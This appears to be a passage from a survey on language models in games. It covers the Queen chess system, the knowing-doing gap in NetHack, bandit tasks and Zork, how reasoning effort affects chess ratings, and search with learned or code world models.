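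The researchers then trained it on about 8,400 explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, after removing those that recommended illegal or bad moves. This produced Queen's first playable version, which had a rating of 1782.

Seven rounds of further training followed. In each round, the system suggested three moves for a position and wrote an analysis of the position after each one. Another language model merged the three analyses into a single explanation of the original position, and the system trained on the result. AlphaGo Zero had learned in a similar way, by copying the conclusions of its own search. Here too, much of the information came from an engine, Stockfish, which filtered out mistakes, provided a good move when all three suggestions were bad, and replaced the system's numerical evaluations with its own.

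Bhaskar and colleagues report these ratings:

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 |
| Queen, final version | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 2071 |
| Queen, first playable version | 1782 |
| First version without the Leela network | 514 (lost every game) |
| First version without the training on questions | 514 (lost every game) |

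The rating method gives 514 to any player that loses all its games, so the true strength could be lower. The figure also belongs to the first version, so the fair comparison is with 1782, not 2697. The language model without Leela lost every game, even though it received a full written list of the pieces and their squares and had the same training on questions and explanations. The version that kept Leela but skipped the questions did no better. All the chess skill was present in Leela's activations, but the language model hadn't learned how to use it.

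The sample explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol were not essential. In another experiment, a program wrote the first explanations by filling in templates with the results of an engine's search. That version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three more rounds, compared with 2346 for the original at the same point. The stiff template explanations, which were based on sound analysis, were at least as useful as the fluent ones by GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker player than the engine.

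### How precise the ratings are

Each rating comes from only 32 games, four against each of eight engines, all starting from one of two openings. Bhaskar and colleagues give no margins of error. For a player of Queen's strength, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about ±160 points after 32 games against these opponents, or somewhat less if many games are draws.

Queen's lead of nearly 500 points over Gemini is too large to be chance, but the gap between Queen and the median grandmaster on Lichess, whose blitz rating is 2730, is far too small to distinguish from it. Queen's rating fell from 2539 to 2434 after one of the training rounds, which could easily be noise.

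Queen's rating is also uncertain because Queen played weakened engines rather than people, and the rating depends on how well the researchers placed those engines on Lichess's scale. Ruoss and colleagues' network rated about 600 points higher against people than against programs, so its 2895 rating and Queen's 2697 don't show which of the two would win a match.

### How much of the skill reaches the words

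Bhaskar and colleagues call the 290-point gap between Queen and the Leela network a form of "verbalization debt", a term from a 2026 paper by Harini S I and colleagues for what is lost when a system has to put a silent expert's knowledge into words. If the gap is accurate, Queen should score about 16% against the network it contains. Queen is still far stronger than any of the general language models in the comparison.

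The language model has access to Leela's activations the whole time it is writing, so it can choose a strong move without expressing the reasons for it. Someone who reads the explanation has only the text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that most of a chess network's skill can be put into words.

The researchers checked whether Queen was just repeating Leela's choice and adding a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. They take this as a sign that Queen makes its own selection. But when several moves are almost equally good, an imprecise copy of Leela would also often choose different moves from Leela.

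Other results suggest that Queen's choice of move is better than the analysis it writes. On 1,000 puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemini. For the whole predicted line of play, the figures were 68.8% and 66.9%, a much smaller lead. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, well below its scores of 3.30 for Gemini and 3.61 for itself. A language model's rating of its own work is questionable evidence, but one of Queen's published explanations does contain a basic error. It recommends a reasonable queen move after stating that a black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

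## Good advice that does not become good moves (late 2024 onwards)

Queen, the system that joins a chess network to a language model, was better at choosing moves than at explaining them, but general language models often have the opposite problem. ChatGPT could explain that a queen can't jump over a knight, yet it made that move in a game. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, meaning the difference between what a model can correctly say about a situation and what it does in it.

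More reading of the same kind seems unlikely to help a model that gives good advice and then makes moves that contradict it, because the model already has the information. A model that gives bad advice and plays badly may not have read enough about the game.

Measuring the gap takes two scores for the same state, one for what the model says and one for what it does. The share of correct statements that the model fails to act on is

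$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{right action} \mid \text{right statement})$$

Suppose a model names the right move in 80 of 100 positions and plays it in 60 of those 80. The gap between naming and playing is $1 - 60/80$, or 25%. The comparison is fair only if the model has the same information and the same opportunity to reason in both tasks, and some experiments don't meet these conditions.

### Known dangers in NetHack

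*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games, from simple errands on a grid to NetHack. In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon full of monsters, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so no walkthrough can give the route, but players have written a lot of general advice.

The models often ended the game shortly after it began by leaving the dungeon. When asked in a separate conversation what leaving the first level would do, they answered correctly. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it described rotten food as very dangerous when asked. Models also died from overeating, even though the prompt warned them about it.

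The scores were low. According to *BALROG*, a guide to the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, the NetHack score depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the model reaches. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best NetHack result at launch, 1.57 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average over all six games, 32.6. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

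Answering the questions was easier than playing. A question about leaving the dungeon draws attention to the danger, while a player has to notice it among everything else on the screen. The researchers also had the models reply with only their next action during play, whereas a model that answers a question can explain its answer. O1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored nearly three times as high on NetHack as the next best model, so a lack of reasoning before each move may explain part of the gap between the models' answers and their play.

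The harness also made some mistakes more likely. In a game about finding a coin in a house, models returned to rooms they had already searched. The harness showed them only their last 16 observations, so they could no longer see that they had searched a room 20 moves earlier.

### Grading the calculation and the action

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a multi-armed bandit, a game so simple that a well-known rule covers every step. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from 5, 10 or 20 buttons. Each button pays a random reward around a fixed average, which the player doesn't know. Pressing the best button found so far is fairly safe, but a new one might be better. The prompt lists every press so far and its reward, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the state of the game.

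The rule is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In the version the model wrote out, it gives each button $a$ the value

$$\text{UCB}(a) = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The player always presses the button with the highest value. The second term is large for buttons with few presses, and it is infinite for a button with none, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

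The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down this rule, work out the values and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the correct button, even if the numbers were slightly off.

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Calculated correctly | 87% |
| After a correct calculation, pressed the right button | 21% |
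| After a correct calculation, pressed the best button it had already tried | 58% |

By these figures the gap is 79%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 64% instead of 58%, perhaps because the two are shares of different totals.) At least 87% of the model's presses would have been right if it had always acted on its correct calculations, but only 21% if it had calculated perfectly and followed through as rarely as before.

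One printed answer shows how this happens. The model had pressed the blue button four times, the green one seven times and the others not at all. It gave blue a value of 1.17 and green 1.47, although both should have been about 1.6. It correctly gave the other buttons an infinite value, with the note "We'll explore these later", but then stated that green had the highest value and pressed green again.

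It's debatable whether the model "knew" the answer here. An untried button had the highest value in its list, but the model then wrongly wrote that green did. The researchers graded the list and the button press, and the model made its mistake between the two, when it had to pick the largest value.

The scoring also implies that the greedy errors, which made up most of the total, were all failures to try something new. A press counted as greedy if it chose the best button tried so far while some other button had a higher value. That other button must have been untried, or it would have been the best one tried so far.

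The models did the same when they played without instructions to use UCB. With ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried only 65% of them in 50 presses, and the smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all sizes tried about 25%. They rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses.

Greedy presses aren't always bad. With 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB did, because UCB uses 20 of its 50 presses to try every button once. Schmied and colleagues consider this a side effect of such a short game. The 79% therefore measures how often the model failed to follow a rule it had been able to apply in writing, which is not quite the same as how badly it played.

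### What practice changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model wrote a short piece of reasoning and named a button. Training made both the reasoning and the choice of button more likely when the answer led to higher rewards, and penalised answers that named no valid button.

After 30,000 updates, both models lost less reward. The share of the ten buttons that the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points, though it had fallen after 10,000 updates. Adding a bonus point for each new button during training raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap on the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train this way, so their evidence is indirect.

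Tic-tac-toe gave a clearer result. In earlier tests by Ruoss and others, leading models had barely beaten a random opponent. The prompt showed the board as nine digits, with 0 for an empty square. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a random opponent, the smallest Gemma averaged 0.15 before training and 0.75 after it. Schmied and colleagues describe 0.15 as winning 15% of games, but on this scale it could also mean 50% wins and 35% losses. Against a search program that plays perfectly, the average rose from −0.95 to 0, so the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing.

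These results depended on listing the legal squares in the prompt. Without the list, the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent. The legal squares were the zeros in the nine digits, so even a trained model had trouble using information that was already in the prompt.

The researchers also tried easier remedies for the bandit games. When they had Gemma 2 27B press every button once at the start, it came close to UCB without any training, so it could evidently choose well among buttons it had results for.

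Fine-tuning a model to copy UCB also worked. After training on 32,000 of UCB's games, a total of 1.6 million button presses, the model played about as well as UCB. Adding the written calculations to the examples made little difference. UCB is a favourable case for imitation learning because it follows a simple rule that a network can reproduce.

Written reasoning mattered more in reinforcement learning. Without it, the trained small model barely matched the untrained version that used it. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the small model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model.

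### A manual for Zork

Zork is a 1977 text adventure in which the player reads descriptions of places and types commands such as "go north". Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play its first commercial instalment, with up to 500 moves per game. Gerrits used two prompts. One gave little more than the game's name, while the other drew on the original manual to explain the commands, combat, general strategy and the goal of bringing treasures back to a trophy case.

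No model scored more than about 75 of the 350 points, and the average score was below 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Neither the manual nor a setting that let the models think for longer made a visible difference. Gerrits ran only five games for each combination of model and prompt, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The models may also have gained little from the manual because their training data already covered Zork. General instructions don't solve puzzles, since a player who knows that treasures belong in the trophy case still has to find them and get past whatever guards them. A manual did help the Civilization program, but it could test the advice in simulations before acting.

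Some failures were not caused by missing advice. ChatGPT returned several times to a mailbox it had already emptied, even though the whole game so far was in its context. It often repeated similar commands for long stretches without making progress. Only Claude ever used the option to give up when stuck.

In the game's maze, Claude wrote that there was a specific solution, which suggests that it had read about the maze, but it didn't produce the solution. It then planned to drop objects to mark its path or to try directions systematically. Gerrits calls the markers redundant because the model could retrace its steps from the record. That seems too harsh, since the maze's passages have the same description and an object on the floor lets a player recognise one. Marking the path was a sound method, but in another game Claude made the serious mistake of using its lantern as a marker and later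 arrived in a dark area without a light.

The models also repeated mistakes from earlier games, even though they could look up their previous chats. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that models similarly learned little from experience in a complex board game.

### What the activations contain

A model's answers may not be the best guide to the information it has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared models' statements during a game with information that linear probes could extract from their activations. Earlier researchers had used the same method to find representations of the board in networks trained on Othello.

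The experiments used three kinds of game, each with important hidden information. In the first, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B at the same time. A table in the prompt gives the points for each combination, but the opponent's habits are hidden. The second is a simplified poker with one secret card per player. In the third, The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word, and everyone gives a one-word clue. The player who doesn't know the word tries to blend in and guess it.

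In the main tests, the researchers told three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, to reply with only an action. They trained probes to recover hidden facts, such as the opponent's card, from the activations just before the model answered. They also asked the models for these facts directly.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout. To check that the probes weren't computing the facts themselves, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. That predictor did no better than chance at identifying a game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone), while the probe did much better. The model had therefore computed something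 that the prompt didn't state directly.

Sobotka and colleagues call these readings "internal beliefs", a term from game theory that doesn't imply anything like human belief. To find out whether the models acted on them, they computed the best response to each one. If $b(a')$ is the estimated probability that the opponent plays $a'$, and $u(a,a')$ is the player's payoff, the best response is

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{a'} b(a')\, u(a,a')$$

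Suppose action A earns 2 points if the opponent plays A and 9 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 6 and 4 respectively. If the opponent plays B 75% of the time, action A earns $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 9 = 7.25$ points on average and action B earns $0.25 \times 6 + 0.75 \times 4 = 4.5$, so A is the best response.

In about 95% of 1,000 games, always playing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. The researchers compared the best response with the model's probabilities for both actions, so the 95% can include games in which the model preferred the right action. In the example, a model that plays A 80% of the time earns 6.7 points on average, less than it would earn by always playing A.

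On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama's own play scored 34.4, while the best response to its decoded belief would have scored about 97.5. The results held when the researchers counted only each model's most probable action.

However, using beliefs is a smaller part of the problem than these figures suggest. The researchers drew the payoffs at random. If the draws were independent, then in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, for example, action B earns 9.6 points instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A player can find the better action there by comparing two pairs of numbers, without any belief about the opponent. Since the models could have earned more in about 95% of games, they must often have fallen short in these easy games too.

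The belief in this test was also simple. The opponent followed a fixed habit, and a simple predictor that saw only the prompt estimated that habit nearly as well as the probe did. So the models had something close to a tally of the opponent's past moves, along with the payoff table, but they combined the two poorly when they had to answer with a single letter.

Part of the problem was that Llama favored the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was the best response, Llama gave it a lower probability that varied widely. Llama still favored A when the researchers listed B first. Pretraining may have made A a more likely answer in general, though the study doesn't establish where the preference comes from.

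Next, the researchers changed the beliefs directly by pushing the activations along the probe's direction. In the two-action games, this shifted the model's play in around 70% of trials towards how it played against an opponent who really had that habit, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about chance. Similar pushes in Othello networks had changed the predicted moves almost perfectly. The link between the decoded belief and the action appears to be weak, but Sobotka and colleagues note that the probe may find only part of a richer representation that the model uses.

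Writing the decoded beliefs about the opponent into the prompt changed the models' actions a great deal and reduced their bias towards A. But it didn't consistently improve their payoffs, even though the beliefs were accurate.

### Why the advice goes unused

The simplest explanation is that the models lack a skill, and that their good advice makes them look more capable than they are. Knowing that rotten food is dangerous is a small part of surviving in NetHack. Reciting a rule such as UCB is easier than applying it, and a model that works out the UCB values must still pick the largest. This explanation fits Zork and NetHack well, because both require long plans that nobody has shown the models can make. It fits the bandit games less well, because the largest Gemma played nearly as well as UCB once it had tried every button.

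Models may also fail to recall what they have read when they need it. A model may have read that leaving the dungeon ends the game, but it may not recall this as reliably when considering "go up the stairs" as when asked about it directly. The correct answers in separate conversations fit this explanation. But poor recall does not explain the failures of a model that had just written an infinite value for an untried button, or of the models that overate despite the warning in their prompt, because the relevant information was already in their context.

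Models can also miss useful information in a long context. Gerrits suggests this happens in Zork, because earlier research had found that models make poor use of material in the middle of a long text. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama after 15 rounds of a two-action game. Using probes, they could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from the model's activations most easily, and those in the middle least easily.

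The prompts in those games were short, so length can't be the only cause. The models also got worse at updating their beliefs as the rounds went by. Probability theory gives the amount by which each new move should change a player's estimate of the opponent's type. The correlation between these prescribed changes and the changes in the models' internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. The models usually adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but by too little.

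Repetition can lead a model to choose badly even when every line is easy to read. Schmied and colleagues took short records of a bandit game and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The smallest Gemma then chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even though the record showed a better one. Gemma 2 27B did so 14% of the time, but it chose greedily instead. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's habit comes from pretraining, because text that has repeated something many times often repeats it again. Reinforcement learning cut the small model's share of such choices from 70% to 35% when there were few repetitions, but helped less when there were many.

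Extra information may do harm too. In one experiment, Sobotka and colleagues gave the models two possible payoff tables for the opponent's type, and sometimes also described the strategies that each type might follow. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time with the tables alone, and less often when the prompt also described the strategies. The prompt with the most description produced the worst choices. The underlying tasks also differed, so the added text may not be the cause, but the result is a reason not to assume that more advice leads to better moves.

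Some advice is too general to determine a move. A Zork player told to "mark your path" still has to work out which object to drop. This explains why manuals and strategy guides often help so little, but it doesn't explain why Gemma failed to follow UCB. UCB specifies the exact button to press, and Gemma still pressed another one most of the time.

No single explanation covers all these cases. In the long games, lack of skill and vague advice probably cause most of the failures. In the short ones, the models had precise information but still fell back on simple habits, such as repeating a familiar action or preferring the letter A. Next-token training does little to make a model's actions depend on its own advice, because most texts contain either advice or a record of play, seldom both for the same game state.

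Writing out the reasoning weakens some of these habits. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered. Their stated beliefs were mostly much more accurate, and the preference for particular letters largely disappeared. Their updating still got worse over the rounds, but more slowly.

GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without such reasoning, had also nearly closed the gap in the simplest games. Playing the best response to its own stated belief would have earned it more in only 8.5% of the two-action games, but in 28.1% of the three-action games.

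## Thinking and searching before a move (late 2024 onwards)

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they act, lost some of the habits that hurt the play of models that answer at once. The effect of written reasoning can be much larger in chess, where one model on the public rating list gains more than 1,300 points when the tester raises its reasoning setting. Writing lets a model try moves and replies and compare the results, as a chess player does before a difficult move. An ordinary program outside the model can also do this kind of search, either by calling the model or by running code the model wrote earlier.

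### A two-move tactic with and without calculation

In this position it is White's turn, and White is a pawn down:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | g1 | g8 |
| Queen | e4 | a2 |
| Rook | e1 | d8 |
| Pawns | f2, g2, h2 | b7, f7, g7, h7 |

White can force checkmate by giving up the queen. After 1. Qe8+, Black's only legal move is 1...Rxe8, and 2. Rxe8 is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. At first glance, 1. Qe8+ looks as foolish as 1. Qxh7+, which also gives check but loses the queen to the king. The queen could instead safely take the pawn on b7.

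A model that replies with only a move has to find this in a single pass through its network for each token. It may well succeed here, since this is one of the best-known patterns in chess. If the black queen were on a3 instead of a2, it could answer 1. Qe8+ Rxe8 2. Rxe8+ by dropping back to f8 to block the check. White could trade the rook for it, but that would leave only kings and pawns, with White still a pawn down. Taking the pawn on b7 would be much better in that position.

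The two positions differ by one square, so recognizing a familiar pattern isn't enough to choose the right move. The network has a fixed number of layers in which to work out where the black queen could go two moves later, and to do something similar for every other promising move. Leela Chess Zero's network can do some of this. Where a network hasn't learned to do it, its move is a guess at what a calculation would have shown.

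In writing, the model can list a few candidate moves, follow the replies to each one and compare where they lead. If $a$ is White's move, $b$ is Black's reply and $c$ is White's next move, the value of $a$ is

$$V(a) = \min_b \max_c \, v(a,b,c)$$

where $v$ is how good the final position is for White. Black picks the reply that is worst for White, and White then picks the best continuation. With the black queen on a2, the move Qe8+ allows only one reply, and the best continuation is mate. After Qxh7+, Black replies Kxh7, and no continuation makes up for the lost queen.

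A position often has around 30 legal moves, so there are about $30^3$, or 27,000, lines of three half-moves. Three candidate moves, with two replies to each and two continuations after each reply, make only 12 lines, which fit into a few hundred words. This smaller search works only if the right move is among the candidates. Human games are a good source of candidates, as the AlphaGo researchers found, but a model that leaves out Qe8+ because it looks absurd won't find it by studying the other moves.

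*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* directly tests written search. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on board games alone. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with a value for each. The researchers then trained it further on search trees written out as text. Each tree covers several moves, the position after each one and the best replies, and ends with a choice. Stockfish supplied the values in these trees.

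In one published example, the model first rates a move to d6 highest. It then writes out its three best moves, looks one step further along each, and chooses a capture on g6, the only winning move. Over many games, its rating rose as the researchers had it consider more moves and look further ahead. But this model had learned an explicit search procedure, whereas a general chatbot's reasoning may contain a search, a few remarks about strategy, or both.

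### More reasoning and fewer blunders

The *LLM Chess* benchmark provided some of the first systematic evidence on general models. It found a large difference between reasoning models and others, but the two groups also differ in age, size and training, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Comparing one model at several reasoning settings is more informative.

Kolasani and colleagues had Stockfish check the moves that models played against a random opponent. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's winning chances by at least 30 percentage points:

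| Model and reasoning setting | Blunders | Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (not a reasoning model) | 31.3% | 4.1% |
| Grok 3 Mini, low | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini, high | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| o4-mini, low | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| o4-mini, medium | 4.2% | 19.5% |

At these rates, o4-mini would make four to five blunders in 40 moves at the low setting, and fewer than two at the medium one. The true number of errors is probably higher, because the formula misses some bad moves in won positions. For example, a player with two extra queens can lose one and still have almost the same winning chances.

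Medium reasoning effort raised o4-mini's rating against the chess engine by about 170 points. OpenAI's o3 won 90% of its games against the random player at low effort and 100% at medium, and its average game shortened from 63.5 half-moves to 40.1. OpenAI's models were also more likely to run out of time at higher settings, because more reasoning takes longer. Kolasani and colleagues excluded these games from the results against the random player but counted them in the results against the engine, which may have hidden part of the benefit of more reasoning.

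### The Game Arena tournament

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, held a chess tournament between eight general-purpose models. It was the first event on Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform where models play each other. The models received the game as text and had no tools. According to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, against Kimi K2, o4-mini and, in the final, xAI's Grok 4.

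Four-game matches give little evidence of the players' exact order, so the organisers ranked them on many more games, most of them played without an audience. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reports more than 40 matches between each pair of models and gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI* reports lower estimates from Magnus Carlsen, who put o3 at around 1200 and Grok at around 800.

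Illegal moves decided many games. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another participant, to illegal moves. That model's results therefore measure how well it follows the rules more than how well it chooses between legal moves.

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena chess ranking, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes that their reasoning refers to familiar ideas such as piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and that they use pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow the search. This is an announcement and not an experiment, and it doesn't establish how much of the written reasoning consists of actual lines of play. In the example above, king safety is a reason to look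 at the moves around the black king, but it doesn't distinguish the position with the queen on a2 from the one with the queen on a3.

### Chess ratings in November 2026

The public rating list lets us compare settings for many more models. These are its figures from late November 2026, with the number of games in brackets:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 623, medium (34) | 1963, high (51) |
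| GPT-5.1 | 487, none (59) | 1430, high (39) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175, none (30) | 1010, high (17) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 188, low (45) | 681, high (52) |
| GPT-5.5 | 523, low (47) | 501, highest (55) |

The high setting of Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1,340 points above the medium one. By the Elo formula, the medium setting should score about one point in 2,200 games against the high one. This prediction is only nominal, because ratings so far apart come from games against very different opponents. Part of the gap may come from illegal moves, which were more common at the medium setting. But the 95% intervals, 480 to 766 and 1813 to 2112, are far apart. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 are wider, at 26 to 324 and 657 to 1364, but they don't overlap either.

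GPT-5.5 is the exception. Some reasoning helped, since it rated only 103 with none, but raising the reasoning setting further made no measurable difference. Its rating was 464 on medium and 378 on high. It probably did write far more at the higher settings, since the recorded cost of its games rose from about $0.50 on low to about $4.20 on the highest.

There are several possible reasons. If a model misplaces a piece early in its reasoning, every line it considers afterward starts from the wrong position. If it misjudges the positions at the end of those lines, it will choose badly between them, however many it examines. Or it may spend the extra text rechecking a move it has already settled on. We can't tell which of these happened without the full reasoning from these games.

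Other models improve with more effort, but only up to a point. Gemini 3 Flash has a rating of 649 at low effort, 1866 at medium and 1755 at high. GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 1225 at low to 1507 at medium, and its ratings at the two higher settings are too close to the medium rating to distinguish from it.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating of any language model on the list, 2243 at medium effort. By the list's conversion, that is about 2130 on the FIDE scale, the level of a strong club player. The rating is based on only 13 games (seven wins, one draw and five losses), and its 95% interval runs from 2038 to 2449. That interval overlaps with the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released nine months earlier, so Gemini 4 Carbon's first place is uncertain. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon has played one game, which it lost.

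Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the best model that doesn't reason first, with a rating of 1643. None of the listed language models released before November 2025 has a higher rating, including those that reason. So for more than two years, continuing a move record gave better results than written reasoning did.

### Why one model has several ratings

Testers disagree widely about the same model. For o3 there are at least four figures:

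| Source | o3's rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | 758 | Games at low effort against an engine, on Chess.com's scale |
| Magnus Carlsen | about 1200 | A grandmaster's judgement |
| Public rating list | 1334 | 27 games, on Lichess's scale |
| Kaggle | 1686 | Games against other language models, converted to a human rating |

Chance accounts for some of this, since the interval on the public list alone runs from 1079 to 1589. The rating scales and reasoning settings also differ. Converting results from games between language models into a human rating is especially uncertain, because a model that forfeits through illegal moves gives its opponent points that a person would not.

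The harness also affects scores. In the *LLM Chess* tests, models can ask for the legal moves, while the Game Arena models had to work them out. When Kolasani and colleagues removed this option, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player fell by almost 30 points and o4-mini's by 10, both at low effort. Showing o4-mini the board in FEN instead of as a diagram raised its score to 95%. Adding the game's earlier moves made little difference.

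The newest models' ratings also differ between lists. The researchers who built Queen measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, while the public list has it at 1587. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 on another tester's leaderboard, about 300 points below its rating on the public list. It is therefore much safer to compare models within one list than across lists.

### What reasoning time doesn't explain

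Even within one list, how much models think does not fully explain the differences in their ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it moves, but its rating is 345. Gemini 3 Pro, which the list dates only five months later, is rated 1963. Ratings also differ widely between models that cost about the same per game. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort are almost 1,700 points apart.

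The newer model may have been trained on more or better chess text, been trained to play chess during post-training, or become better at careful step-by-step work in general, which would also help with chess. Elon Musk said of Grok 4's play in the tournament that xAI had spent "almost no effort on chess". Google DeepMind has produced large amounts of chess data with engine evaluations for research, but it isn't publicly known whether any of it was used to train Gemini.

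Comparing two settings of one model avoids much of this difficulty, because the network is usually the same, but it still doesn't measure what thinking adds to what the model learned from reading. A model trained to work everything out in writing may play unusually badly when a tester turns the writing off. Claude Opus 4.5's 175 points without reasoning therefore don't measure what it learned from game text. Chat models without reasoning could also play far better with a different prompt, as the experiments with GPT-4o showed.

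### A model that supplies every part of a search

A program can also do the searching and consult the model at each step. This is how AlphaGo worked, but AlphaGo's search relied on ordinary code for the rules. In the external version of the search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, the model supplies the rules too. It has learned to perform three tasks:

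- Given a position and a move, it writes the next position.
- Given a position, it writes the legal moves, or the final result if the game is over.
- For each legal move, it writes the predicted winning chance, in one of 64 ranges.

The search starts by asking for the moves and values in the current position. It turns the values $Q$ into a starting probability for each move $a$ in position $s$:

$$P(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

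The sum covers the few moves with the highest values, and a move outside this group gets only the last term. Here $n$ is the number of legal moves, $\tau$ controls how strongly the search prefers moves with higher values, and the small number $\varepsilon$ gives every move some chance. The search then follows one line after another, as AlphaGo did. At each new position, the model writes out the position and its moves, and the search uses the best value there to update its estimates of the moves that led to it. The starting probabilities come from Stockfish's values rather than from the moves people tended to play, which AlphaGo used.

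The ratings rose steadily with the number of simulated lines per move:

| Simulations | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling added about 50 points. The total gain was 286 points, about a third of the roughly 900 that search and playouts added to AlphaGo's copying network. This is probably because the values already contain the results of Stockfish's searches, so there was less to gain from searching further.

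The absolute ratings need some caution because the researchers tied them to the blitz ratings of Stockfish's levels, and their own search is too slow for blitz. But memorization explains little of the result. Only 10% of the positions in the test games were in the training data, and almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 were.

The model was also a reliable substitute for the rules. On boards with randomly placed pieces, it wrote the correct next position 99.6% of the time. At that rate, a line of ten half-moves has about a 96% chance of being right throughout, if the errors are independent. The search discards a line when a reply is in the wrong format, but it would not catch an incorrect position in the right format, and would continue from it.

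The method also worked in other games. In Connect Four, where players try to line up four discs, 1,000 simulations added about 400 points. In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, 500 simulations added 335 points. The model hadn't had enough training to keep track of Hex positions by itself, so an ordinary program tracked them.

This training required a great deal of data from strong engines, and the model can't hold a conversation because the data contained only games. The result shows that a language model's design can support every part of a search, but the method doesn't help with a game that has no engine.

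### Turning a rule book into a program

A newly invented game has rules but no engine or archive of played games. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate the rules into a Python program, called a code world model, and uses search to choose the moves.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions such a program needs. They return the legal moves, carry out a move, determine whose turn it is, show each player what that player may see, and give the rewards at the end. If the game has hidden information, another function has to produce situations that fit what a player has seen. In poker, for example, it might deal the opponent a possible hand.

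Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and five recorded games between players that moved at random. The model wrote a first version of the program, and the researchers' software tested it against every step of the recordings. If the program predicted a wrong position or rejected a legal move, the model received the error and tried again, up to 500 times. Generalised chess, one of four games the researchers invented for the study, took about five calls to the model on average. A search then used the finished program to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

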